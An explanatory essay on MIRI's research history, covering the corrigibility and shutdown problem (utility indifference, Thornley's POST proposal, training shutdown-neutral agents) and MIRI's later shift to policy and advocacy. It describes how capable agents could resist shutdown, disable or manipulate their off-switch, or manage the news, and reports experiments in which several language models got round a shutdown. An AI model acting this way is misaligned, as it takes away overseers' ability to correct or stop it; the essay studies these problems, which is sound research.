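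Christiano also expected research to get easier, unlike Yudkowsky. He agreed that people would have to align the first really dangerous AI correctly on the first try, but thought they could learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. He also thought that AI able to greatly speed up alignment research would probably exist before AI able to overpower humanity. If so, progress up to 2022 was a poor guide to future progress, and Soares's estimate of a century, which assumed a constant pace, was too long. Christiano also doubted some of the theory's applications. He thought the agreements between AI systems that Yudkowsky feared were unlikely to matter at first, because early systems would be too messy to reason about one another's code and would have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do.

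In the discussion under Christiano's post, one reader mentioned having written a private list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked why it had been private and urged people to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. He also had a partial defence of his inference from MIRI's failure, because the failed attempt was not his only evidence. His own list gave a separate argument that corrigibility conflicts with the pursuit of almost any goal.

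Soares's post the following month came closer to an answer, though he did not present it as one. He called the problem "normally hard" and blamed his own failure partly on a lack of skill, which conceded much of what Christiano had said about inferring the problem's difficulty from MIRI's record. He remained pessimistic because he saw only a handful of people working on what he considered the real problem, and he did not expect them to finish in time.

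## Why did MIRI fail to find a formula for an AI that accepts being shut down?

In point 23 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had "tried and failed" to design an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. The agents MIRI studied maximise expected utility, meaning they give every outcome a number and choose the action whose outcomes have the highest average. Such an agent has a reason to interfere with its off-switch whenever it values being shut down more or less than carrying on. MIRI knew a way to make the two values equal, but the agent then had no reason to keep the switch working.

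The failure mattered to Yudkowsky because he saw only two basic approaches to alignment. One was to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and so needs no off-switch. The other was to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't fully share human values but accepts correction. He thought the first was far too complicated for an initial attempt. The second looked less hopeless to him but still unworkable, because an AI can't pursue its goals once it's shut down ("you can't bring the coffee if you're dead"), so almost any other goal conflicts with accepting shutdown.

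### Five requirements and two utility functions

MIRI published its main attempt, *Corrigibility*, in January 2015, a month after its first research agenda. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted an AI that would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not deceive them, repair broken safety measures or at least report that they were broken, and pass these traits on to any AI it built. They studied a shutdown button because it was the simplest case of correction, and did not expect anyone to fit one to a real AI.

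Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U<sub>N</sub>, for normal operation, is their first attempt at stating what they want, and they need a button because it may be wrong. U<sub>S</sub> gives a high value to shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into a single function, U, that meets five requirements:

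1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build new agents and subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

A weak program can easily meet all of these, because it will never think of disabling the button or talking its programmers out of using it. The problem appears only in agents capable enough to consider such options.

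### Why a fixed value for shutdown fails

The obvious way to combine the functions is to use U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Suppose normal operation gives the agent 10 units of utility and shutdown gives it 2. If the programmers are about to press the button, the agent will give up as many as 8 units to stop them. It might use time and computing power to try to persuade them that nothing is wrong.

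If shutdown is worth 12 instead, the agent will give up as much as 2 to have the button pressed. An agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do damage so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems are general. If the agent can make pressing less likely at some loss to itself, it will do so when the value of shutdown is low enough. It will also accept a loss to make pressing more likely, if it can, when that value is high enough.

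Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 50, it again has a reason to protect itself from the button. If its prospects get worse, it has a reason to seek shutdown. The value of shutdown therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had already suggested a way to make an AI accept being shut down. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This would make misbehaving only slightly harder for a superintelligent AI, which could first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong therefore proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

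In the example, the designers add 8 to the shutdown case, so that both cases are worth 10. In general, they add a correction term that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | button not pressed; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | button pressed; a]

Here E is the agent's expected value. The first part of the term adds the value the agent would have expected without the shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. With the correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up even the smallest amount of value to make pressing more or less likely.

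But the agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it could gain 0.1 utility by disconnecting the button from the machinery it is supposed to stop. If someone then presses the button, the machinery will keep running, which has a very low value under U<sub>S</sub>, say −100. The table shows how the agent compares its options.

| First action | Normal operation | Shutdown case before correction | Correction | Shutdown case after correction |
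|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the button connected | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Disconnect it | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

The correction grows until it offsets the loss, so disconnecting the button is better by 0.1 whether or not anyone presses it. Changing −100 to −1,000,000 would make no difference. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown command took even slightly more effort, the agent would not do it.

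This breaks the fourth requirement. *Utility indifference*, Arbital's encyclopedia entry on the method, lists as its first condition that the AI should want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but his agent still behaves as if it had false beliefs, and so takes bad gambles.

### Managing the news

With the correction, the agent behaves exactly like one that is maximising U<sub>N</sub> and is certain that nobody will press the button, which causes another problem. Suppose the agent is about to see a coin toss, and U<sub>N</sub> gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the normal case is worth 10. The correction makes the shutdown case worth 10 as well,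 so the agent builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues called this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis had used in criticising a theory of rational choice. The agent acts as though committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Using an arm to press the button after a coin toss is harmless, but an agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that people shut it down. If it knew that its programmers would shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

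The four researchers thought that a better account of counterfactuals might fix this fault, which links it to the decision theory in MIRI's agenda. They were less hopeful about getting the agent to maintain the button. An agent that maximises U<sub>N</sub> exactly until someone presses the button can't use any resources to maintain it, so the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. The designers therefore have to specify how much the agent should use for upkeep. If they set no limit, the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

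The researchers had also assumed that the programmers could write U<sub>S</sub>. But it is unclear what a capable AI should do if it receives the shutdown signal halfway through putting up a building. Stopping every machine at once might injure people nearby, and taking the building down safely could require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

The researchers concluded that their proposals left even this simple problem "wide-open". They did not prove that a formula was impossible, but they suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work. They also thought a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it.

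### Can an AI that is unsure of its goal do better?

An AI that is trying to do what people want, but is unsure what that is, might take a request to shut down as a sign that it has made a mistake. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an agent will accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that their result depends on the AI already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The paper offers a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates. Developers would still need to make sure training gave the AI the transformed goal.

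Soares and colleagues had expected uncertainty to fail when the programmers make a mistake about what the AI should learn. They imagined an AI told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers plan to tell it if they are unhappy. It might be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Ryan Carey took up the same problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal model of an AI that learns a person's goals by working with them. If the AI's model of possible goals is wrong and its makers apply the usual patches, it can fail each of the 2015 requirements he examined. A shutdown button is meant for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, so a solution that relies on the AI having the right model offers little protection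 in those cases.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which assumptions make the problem hard. His three theorems apply to any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, including agents that don't maximise expected utility. Most of these conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome, seem necessary for competence.

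He first proved that an agent meeting these conditions will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what happens when no one presses the button, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what happens when someone does. This result is like the example with 10 and 2, but it doesn't require the agent to give outcomes numerical values.

Next he showed that a useful agent will nearly always have such a preference. Imagine an AI whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and can discover from zero to five facts in either. Between two lives of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. That makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal, it can count the two lives as equal in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason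 to want the button pressed or left alone.

The last theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. If the fact-finding AI is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, it may also give up today's 50 to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. A less patient agent would sacrifice less, but it would also be less useful.

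Thornley meant the theorems as a guide to solutions. An agent that leaves its button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so designers can look for one they could safely drop. In 2024 he found none that was clearly both possible and helpful to drop. The most natural candidate was to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. But there are countless ways to interfere, including misleading arguments, decoy buttons and help from other agents, and developers couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only an aversion to the tricks it met in training.

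### Dropping the complete ranking

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. The agent prefers a life with five facts to one of the same length with four, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many facts each contains.

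This differs from rating the two as equal. Someone who rates pistachio and mint ice cream as exactly equal should choose mint once the shop adds chocolate chips to it, while someone who simply has no preference may still have none after the improvement. Utility indifference requires the designers to keep two values exactly balanced while the agent's prospects change. POST doesn't require this, because no improvement to the long life can make the agent prefer it to the short one.

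Thornley proves from POST and some further conditions that the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment. This person would still save for retirement but would not pay for protection against death. Armstrong's agent instead behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down, so it neglects anything useful only in a shutdown.

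POST has several gaps, most of which Thornley discusses himself:

- *Free resistance.* The agent won't pay to avoid shutdown, but it may block the button if doing so happens to serve its goals. Thornley's example is an AI that builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. An agent that saved 0.1 in every length of life by breaking its button would break it, as in the 2015 example. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.
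- *Recklessness.* Suppose honest work earns the user $1 now, with a 99% chance that the agent survives to earn $100 more. Theft earns $2 now, but leaves only a 1% chance of the further $100. Work brings in $100 on average and theft $3. The agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more in a short life and a dollar more in a long one. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and retrain it.
- *Managing the news.* Suppose a long life is worth 2 after bad news and 5 after good news. The agent expects a 50% chance of a long life with bad news and a 10% chance of one with good news, so its long lives are worth 2.5 on average. It could build a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf after good news, which raises the 10% to 40% and the average to about 3.3. The agent builds the robot unless this costs too much. Thornley expects such arrangements to be expensive and easy to notice.

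The proposal also covers only shutdown, whereas MIRI wanted an AI that accepts every kind of correction. But Thornley thinks that shutdown may be enough to improve developers' chances. Yudkowsky feared that people would have only one attempt, but if POST works, developers need to get only this simple property right the first time, and can then retrain the AI as often as they like.

### Training agents to be neutral

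In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a way of training neural networks to satisfy POST. An agent goes through the same small world many times and gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length of life. In one version, if the agent chose the long life in both of its first two runs, its reward on the third is multiplied by 0.9 for another long life and by about 1.11 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much reward as possible in that life.

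The worlds were grids of up to 25 squares, with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. Agents trained by two standard methods were tested on 200 grids they had never seen. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality about length, and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, where a perfect usefulness score is 1. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way. A language model given similar situations as multiple-choice questions scored 0.96 and 1.0.

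The results show that gradient descent can produce this unusual pattern of preferences and that the pattern carries over to new cases of the same kind. They don't show how a capable agent would behave if it understood what shutdown was and had many ways to avoid it. Cullen and colleagues called for experiments in larger and more realistic settings.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. If pressing the delay button lets an agent collect a second coin, an ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows with the value of what the agent could have gained by running longer. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness scores leave this loss out, because they compare the agent only with the best it could have done in a life of the length it chose. Thornley would reply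 that outside such puzzles an agent can rarely determine how long it will run, so it will seldom have to choose at random. Even then, POST prevents the agent from giving anything up to keep itself running when its users would want it to.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes training an AI whose only goal is to defer to human control, so that no other goal competes with it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that other approaches treat corrigibility as a limit on some further aim, such as making the world good, and that this aim always gives the AI a reason to resist human control. His AI would have no moral values and no separate aim of avoiding harm. Developers would reward it for being willing to shut down or give up power.

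In the 2015 notation, this removes U<sub>N</sub>. The agent does useful work only because the people in charge ask for it, so a shutdown takes away nothing it cares about. But someone still has to define deference. Thornley points out that an AI is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user, and that the difference depends partly on what people want. He chose POST because it doesn't require the AI to learn such a complicated concept. An AI with no values except obedience would also serve a malicious controller as readily as a good one.

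### Other results of 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closer than MIRI did to an impossibility proof. It shows that no single reward function, giving the agent one number at each step, can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments the agent can switch itself off for good, or tamper with its rewards so that every later one is more than twice as large as any it could have earned without tampering. The paper instead keeps several safety values separate from the reward for performance. The proof doesn't rule out a single reward function that works in a particular environment where tampering is impossible.

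*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also moves away from a single scale. It argues for preferences that leave some options unranked and for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another. If the designers ranked safety higher, a small gain like the 0.1 in the example could never outweigh a safety value.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) deliberately drops the third requirement and makes shutdown the AI's goal. Developers would keep the AI in a sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside it. An AI able to break out would press the button immediately, warning people not to build anything stronger. The paper sketches a proof that nobody would create a dangerous AI under this scheme, but acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. It assumes that developers foresee every dangerous capability,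 that capabilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI pursues the right goal, and that people heed the warning.

### Is a well-understood failure progress?

Soares and colleagues expected their attempts to "fail in enlightening ways", and to some extent they did. Designers now know what is wrong with the natural idea of making shutdown and normal operation equally valuable. Thornley started from the 2015 results, saw that he could drop the assumption of a complete ranking, and helped test the alternative on neural networks. MIRI did not publish its 2017 programme, so outsiders had nothing comparable to build on.

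However, MIRI wanted a design and didn't get one. According to *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, a later explanation of the 2015 paper, the paper's results are straightforward consequences of expected-utility maximisation. If so, proving them was a modest achievement. It then took other people about ten years to progress to experiments with small grids and multiple-choice questions. The old faults have also proved hard to remove, since Thornley's agents can still manage the news.

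The 2015 paper meets the standard MIRI set for deconfusion, because people can now say exactly why an attractive idea fails. That saves later researchers from repeating the mistake, but it doesn't give developers a way to make an AI accept shutdown. Yudkowsky could fairly call the work a failure in 2022, even though it was among the MIRI results that other researchers found most useful to build on.

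### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

Yudkowsky thought results about expected-utility maximisers were relevant to language models, though this is not obvious, because nobody writes a utility function into a language model. He expected training on hard problems to produce a general skill at finding ways to reach goals, including by avoiding shutdown. A trained-in willingness to be shut down would then be an exception, like 2 + 2 = 5 in his earlier example, and would probably break in new situations.

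Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a more formal argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a trained agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or go to a state that it can visit again and again. It receives the reward for shutdown once, but receives the other state's reward on every visit. If its learned goal leads it to shut down, the reward for shutdown must therefore be larger than the reward for a single visit. Swapping the two rewards gives a goal that fits the training equally well but leads the agent to stay on. So for every learned goal that leads the agent to shut down, there is at least one that leads it to stay on, and there are more if the agent has more states to revisit.

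Thorstad objects that this matters only if training is equally likely to produce each of these goals. Someone who has learned not to steal ordinary snakes does not have an even chance of stealing an albino one just because they have never seen one. Trained networks also apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly, so an AI that has learned to honour requests to stop will probably honour many that differ from those in its training.

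Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorems leave out what the agent learns from the shutdown request itself. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10 and shutdown 2. If people urgently ask the agent to stop because they fear a catastrophe, and the agent cares at all about human wishes, it may conclude that carrying on is worth less than 2 and shut down willingly. Thornley's conclusion would then also require assuming that the agent cares very little about what people want or badly misunderstands it. The example of the AI that drugs people shows that such a misunderstanding is possible, but not that it is likely.

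Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5 but was still 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

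Thorstad takes this as evidence that the models mostly misunderstood what people wanted, and that clear instructions solve much of the problem. This is reasonable for these models and this task, in which resisting shutdown did no harm and gained them little except a few more answers. But the experiment did not test Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about much more capable systems in situations their training did not cover.

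The theorems show that a network whose preferences meet certain conditions will interfere with its off-switch, but they don't establish whether any particular network meets those conditions. Thorstad thinks an ordinary concern for human wishes may be enough to violate one of them. Thornley answers that an aversion to interfering has to be both general and strong, because a patient agent may eventually find an opportunity that outweighs it. He wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to measure how strong such an aversion was.

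## Why did MIRI turn to policy and communication, and why did its theory team leave?

MIRI turned to policy because its leaders thought governments were more likely to halt the most advanced AI development than researchers were to solve alignment in time, though they considered both very unlikely. They began the change in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public debate, and explained it in January 2024. The agent foundations team left that June because Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that its work would yield significant results soon enough, though MIRI did not report finding an error in the theory.

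### A better reception than MIRI expected

Many people at MIRI had long thought it unwise to talk much about how powerful AI could become, because this might encourage others to build it faster. They were also used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments. In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he published an essay in *TIME* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. Harlan Stewart, who later revived MIRI's newsletter, reported that the essay was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

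Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI hired that year to manage its communications, wrote that the public was "far more receptive" than MIRI had expected. She thought people who could try GPT-4 for themselves no longer saw AGI as remote science fiction. The essay also caused MIRI some trouble by saying that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Duleba, who had helped edit the draft, called the wording a mistake because nobody had anticipated how people would react to it.

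In October 2023 MIRI announced new leadership to match its new focus. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive after a trial period that began in February. He replaced Soares, who became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He said wider awareness of AI had since opened up "new social and political possibilities", and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

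The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund research he chose, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organization. The opinions of individual leaders therefore mattered to the research teams. Soares and Yudkowsky originally sponsored the agent foundations team.

At the end of 2023, Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on the worst risks from AI. His *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still described MIRI as an institute that studies "the technical challenges" of making smarter-than-human AI safe, although MIRI had announced the month before that technical research was no longer its top priority. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the meeting by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. At the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted this much interest.

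### A plan that MIRI itself thought unlikely to work

Bourgon explained the reasoning in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. He wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from malicious or careless users. If governments would not go that far, he thought the best alternative was an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Communication would support this goal, and research would continue, but probably as a lower priority.

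MIRI had always known that such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce. Until recently it had placed much more hope in a technical solution, even though researchers had made little relevant progress towards one. It changed its mind because it lost hope that technical work would finish in time and gained some hope of persuading people. Besides the reaction to Yudkowsky's essay, Bourgon cited public warnings by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also cited a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

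MIRI also changed course partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The models made it seem more plausible that developers could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years. The majority expected AGI in less than ten years, far sooner than the century that Soares thought research like MIRI's would need.

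Bourgon also wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what it needed, "including at MIRI". This frank admission covers both agent foundations and the 2017 programme, and Bourgon was measuring them against everything required to align a superintelligence. A team could have proved several important theorems and still have fallen far short of that. The admission adds little to what Soares and Yudkowsky had written in 2021 and 2022.

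Bourgon described policy as "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan he knew of as even less likely to. Suppose, with made-up figures, that MIRI had given a technical solution a 3% chance and an international halt a 1% chance. If the public's reaction raised the chance of a halt to 5%, MIRI would have a reason to switch without thinking any worse of its research. MIRI did also become more pessimistic about research. But its leaders already saw the research as hopeless in 2022, and MIRI did not make policy its priority then. The change in public opinion therefore probably did more to cause the switch than any new discovery about the theory.

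The comparison considers how likely each outcome is, but a small institute should also ask how much its own work can raise that likelihood. MIRI had spent a decade on mathematics and programming and had little experience of politics. US law also restricts how much lobbying a charity can do, so MIRI had to leave much of the advocacy to allied organisations.

### Objections to the new priorities

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, had joined in 2023 after working in machine learning labs and start-ups. In a footnote to the update, she agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought that research was its greater advantage in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus.

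Thiergart wanted MIRI to change its research to support regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could measure danger scientifically. She also wanted more experiments, and thought MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for this work. Over the next one to three years, she had more hope of influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than of substantial regulatory success.

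MIRI acted on part of her advice. In 2024 it started a technical governance team with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first members, and planned to expand it to between five and eight people. According to Stewart, the team would look for weaknesses in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, research alternative standards and advise policymakers. MIRI therefore continued to do research, but mostly on how to stop or regulate AI and much less on how to align it.

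Other readers disputed the pessimism behind the decision. One thought that foundational research might solve alignment within ten years. By this reader's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look stuck just before somebody finds the right concept. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, because they were committed to absolute rest. Once Einstein dropped that idea, the problem was quickly resolved.

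The example shows that slow progress doesn't prove a problem is hopeless. But it was chosen because it succeeded, so we can't infer from it how often a stalled field recovers within a decade. It does support the reader's more modest proposal to fund more people whose assumptions differ from MIRI's. That proposal is compatible with MIRI's doubts about its own approach.

Another critic favoured a pause in AI development but feared that MIRI was too confident about how hard alignment is, and that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, the public might stop listening to anyone who had called for a pause. A MIRI employee answered that policymakers need to understand only that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. The employee also admitted to assuming that "we won't crack open alignment in time", and said they would otherwise be much less keen on government intervention.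 MIRI's case for policy therefore depends partly on its low expectations for research.

### How the agent foundations team left

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. AI capabilities had advanced rapidly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". They had moved on to other priorities.

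Senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity provides a legal home for a project with its own restricted funding. They rejected both ideas and decided that "parting ways made the most sense", but did not explain why. In the newsletter, MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work" without assessing any particular result. One reader asked MIRI for a post-mortem on the research.

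Demski, who had been on the team, wrote more bluntly that August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for more than a month, and dealing with the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. But several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, which suggests that MIRI as a whole did not consider the work worthless.

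Bensinger described the leaders' position similarly in the discussion under the newsletter. He wrote that they did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, although he considered its existence a net benefit.

MIRI does not seem to have been short of money. At the end of 2024, it expected to hold $16 million, enough for just over two years. It aimed to keep at least two years of reserves, so it had little to spare, and it was hiring for communications and governance. But it did not name cost as a reason for the team's departure, and a group with its own funding would have cost it much less. Support for the theory had also been weakening for years. MIRI says that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and that in 2021 and 2022 it kept the agent foundations team the same size without trying to expand it.

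Some outsiders thought the separation was good for the theory. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the field should keep this kind of research ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working at an institute that had little hope for their work. Another thought the researchers might now attract funders who disliked MIRI's politics. These were advantages, but the researchers first had to find salaries and an institutional home.

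Like the 2020 verdict on the 2017 programme, this decision depended on estimates of when AGI would arrive, and the colleague who answered 52 years in the poll could reasonably have disagreed with it. But while Soares had said that the theory behind the 2017 programme might be flawed, MIRI did not suggest the same about agent foundations.

### What would a halt be for?

One commenter was surprised that MIRI would not even sponsor the team at arm's length. The commenter argued that if governments pause AI development, the benefit comes from what people do with the extra time, so an institute campaigning for a pause should want somebody working on the problems that people must solve before the pause ends.

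Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He sorted possible projects by whether they concerned alignment and whether they would be valuable with or without a pause. MIRI was open to all four combinations if it found a promising project that suited it. But its main efforts went into making a halt more likely and improving the world's understanding of the situation.

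This answers the suspicion that MIRI had turned against alignment research altogether, but it doesn't explain why agent foundations would be a poor use of a long halt. MIRI's stated objection was that the work would take too long, and a successful halt would remove that objection. If a handful of researchers really need a century, an indefinite halt could give them time to finish. The objection applies fully only if MIRI's policy work fails or wins a halt of only a few years.

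Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason, which appears in another footnote to the January update. They believed humanity should first enhance human minds, for instance by copying them into computers, and leave the alignment of superintelligent AI to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, the world loses less if theoretical work stops now. The commenter had already considered a version of this plan and argued that such people would presumably benefit from as much earlier work as possible. A field with so few experienced researchers might also be hard to restart after a break of several decades.

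Another reader objected that people should try to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful insights. By this measure, a ten-year pause with one insight a year is worth as much as a five-year pause with two a year, and a pause with no research is worth nothing. MIRI can still reasonably specialise in the delay if others supply the insights. By this reasoning, its strategy made it more important for agent foundations research to survive elsewhere, and most of the former team did try to continue the work.

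### Governance papers, a book and a public campaign

In May 2024 MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. It believed nothing less would prevent disaster. Its technical governance team has since tried to show what a shutdown would involve.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. In one, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today. In another, countries slow down one another's projects by sabotaging them or threatening to. According to the report, the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable unless the world builds an off switch and then halts, which is one of the four scenarios. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It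 would stop dangerous advances in capability while letting people use safe existing AI. The draft gives negotiators something specific to criticise, but it isn't evidence that rival governments would sign or keep to it.

MIRI's best-known work since the change is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI development to alchemy, because companies are building software they don't understand. Yudkowsky expected to put some people off, but thought somebody had to "say what's actually happening".

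*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book became an immediate bestseller and that Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. The sales and attention show that the message spread, but they don't show that it was right. Kraus (2025), who reviewed the book for the legal publication *Lawfare* in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, did not think it had settled the matter. A critic of *The Problem*, a shorter explanation that MIRI published the same year, thought it relied too heavily on the assumption that AI would progress very fast. The critic argued that if people had three years to study systems close to human ability before superintelligence arrived, it would be much harder to say whether AI was likely to take over.

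Donors supported the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the institute raised $3.4 million in December 2025, including $1.6 million in matching funds. This was short of its $6 million goal but still MIRI's largest fundraiser. About 350 people gave, more than half of them for the first time. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

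For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material and do more to help others raise the alarm. It nevertheless started AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary. It also covers jobs, privacy and other subjects that interest people who don't yet worry about extinction. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) also lists six new papers by the governance team, a newspaper article calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and a public debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed by endorsing a treaty against superintelligence.

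In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertisements in New York. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a LessWrong post, welcomed the effort but doubted that the campaign's film would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it appeals to viewers' feelings about human extinction without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill people. Another user thought the film was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might be dangerous. The criticism points to a real difficulty for MIRI, which has to present a long argument to a new audience that may give it only a minute.

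### Has the bet on policy paid off?

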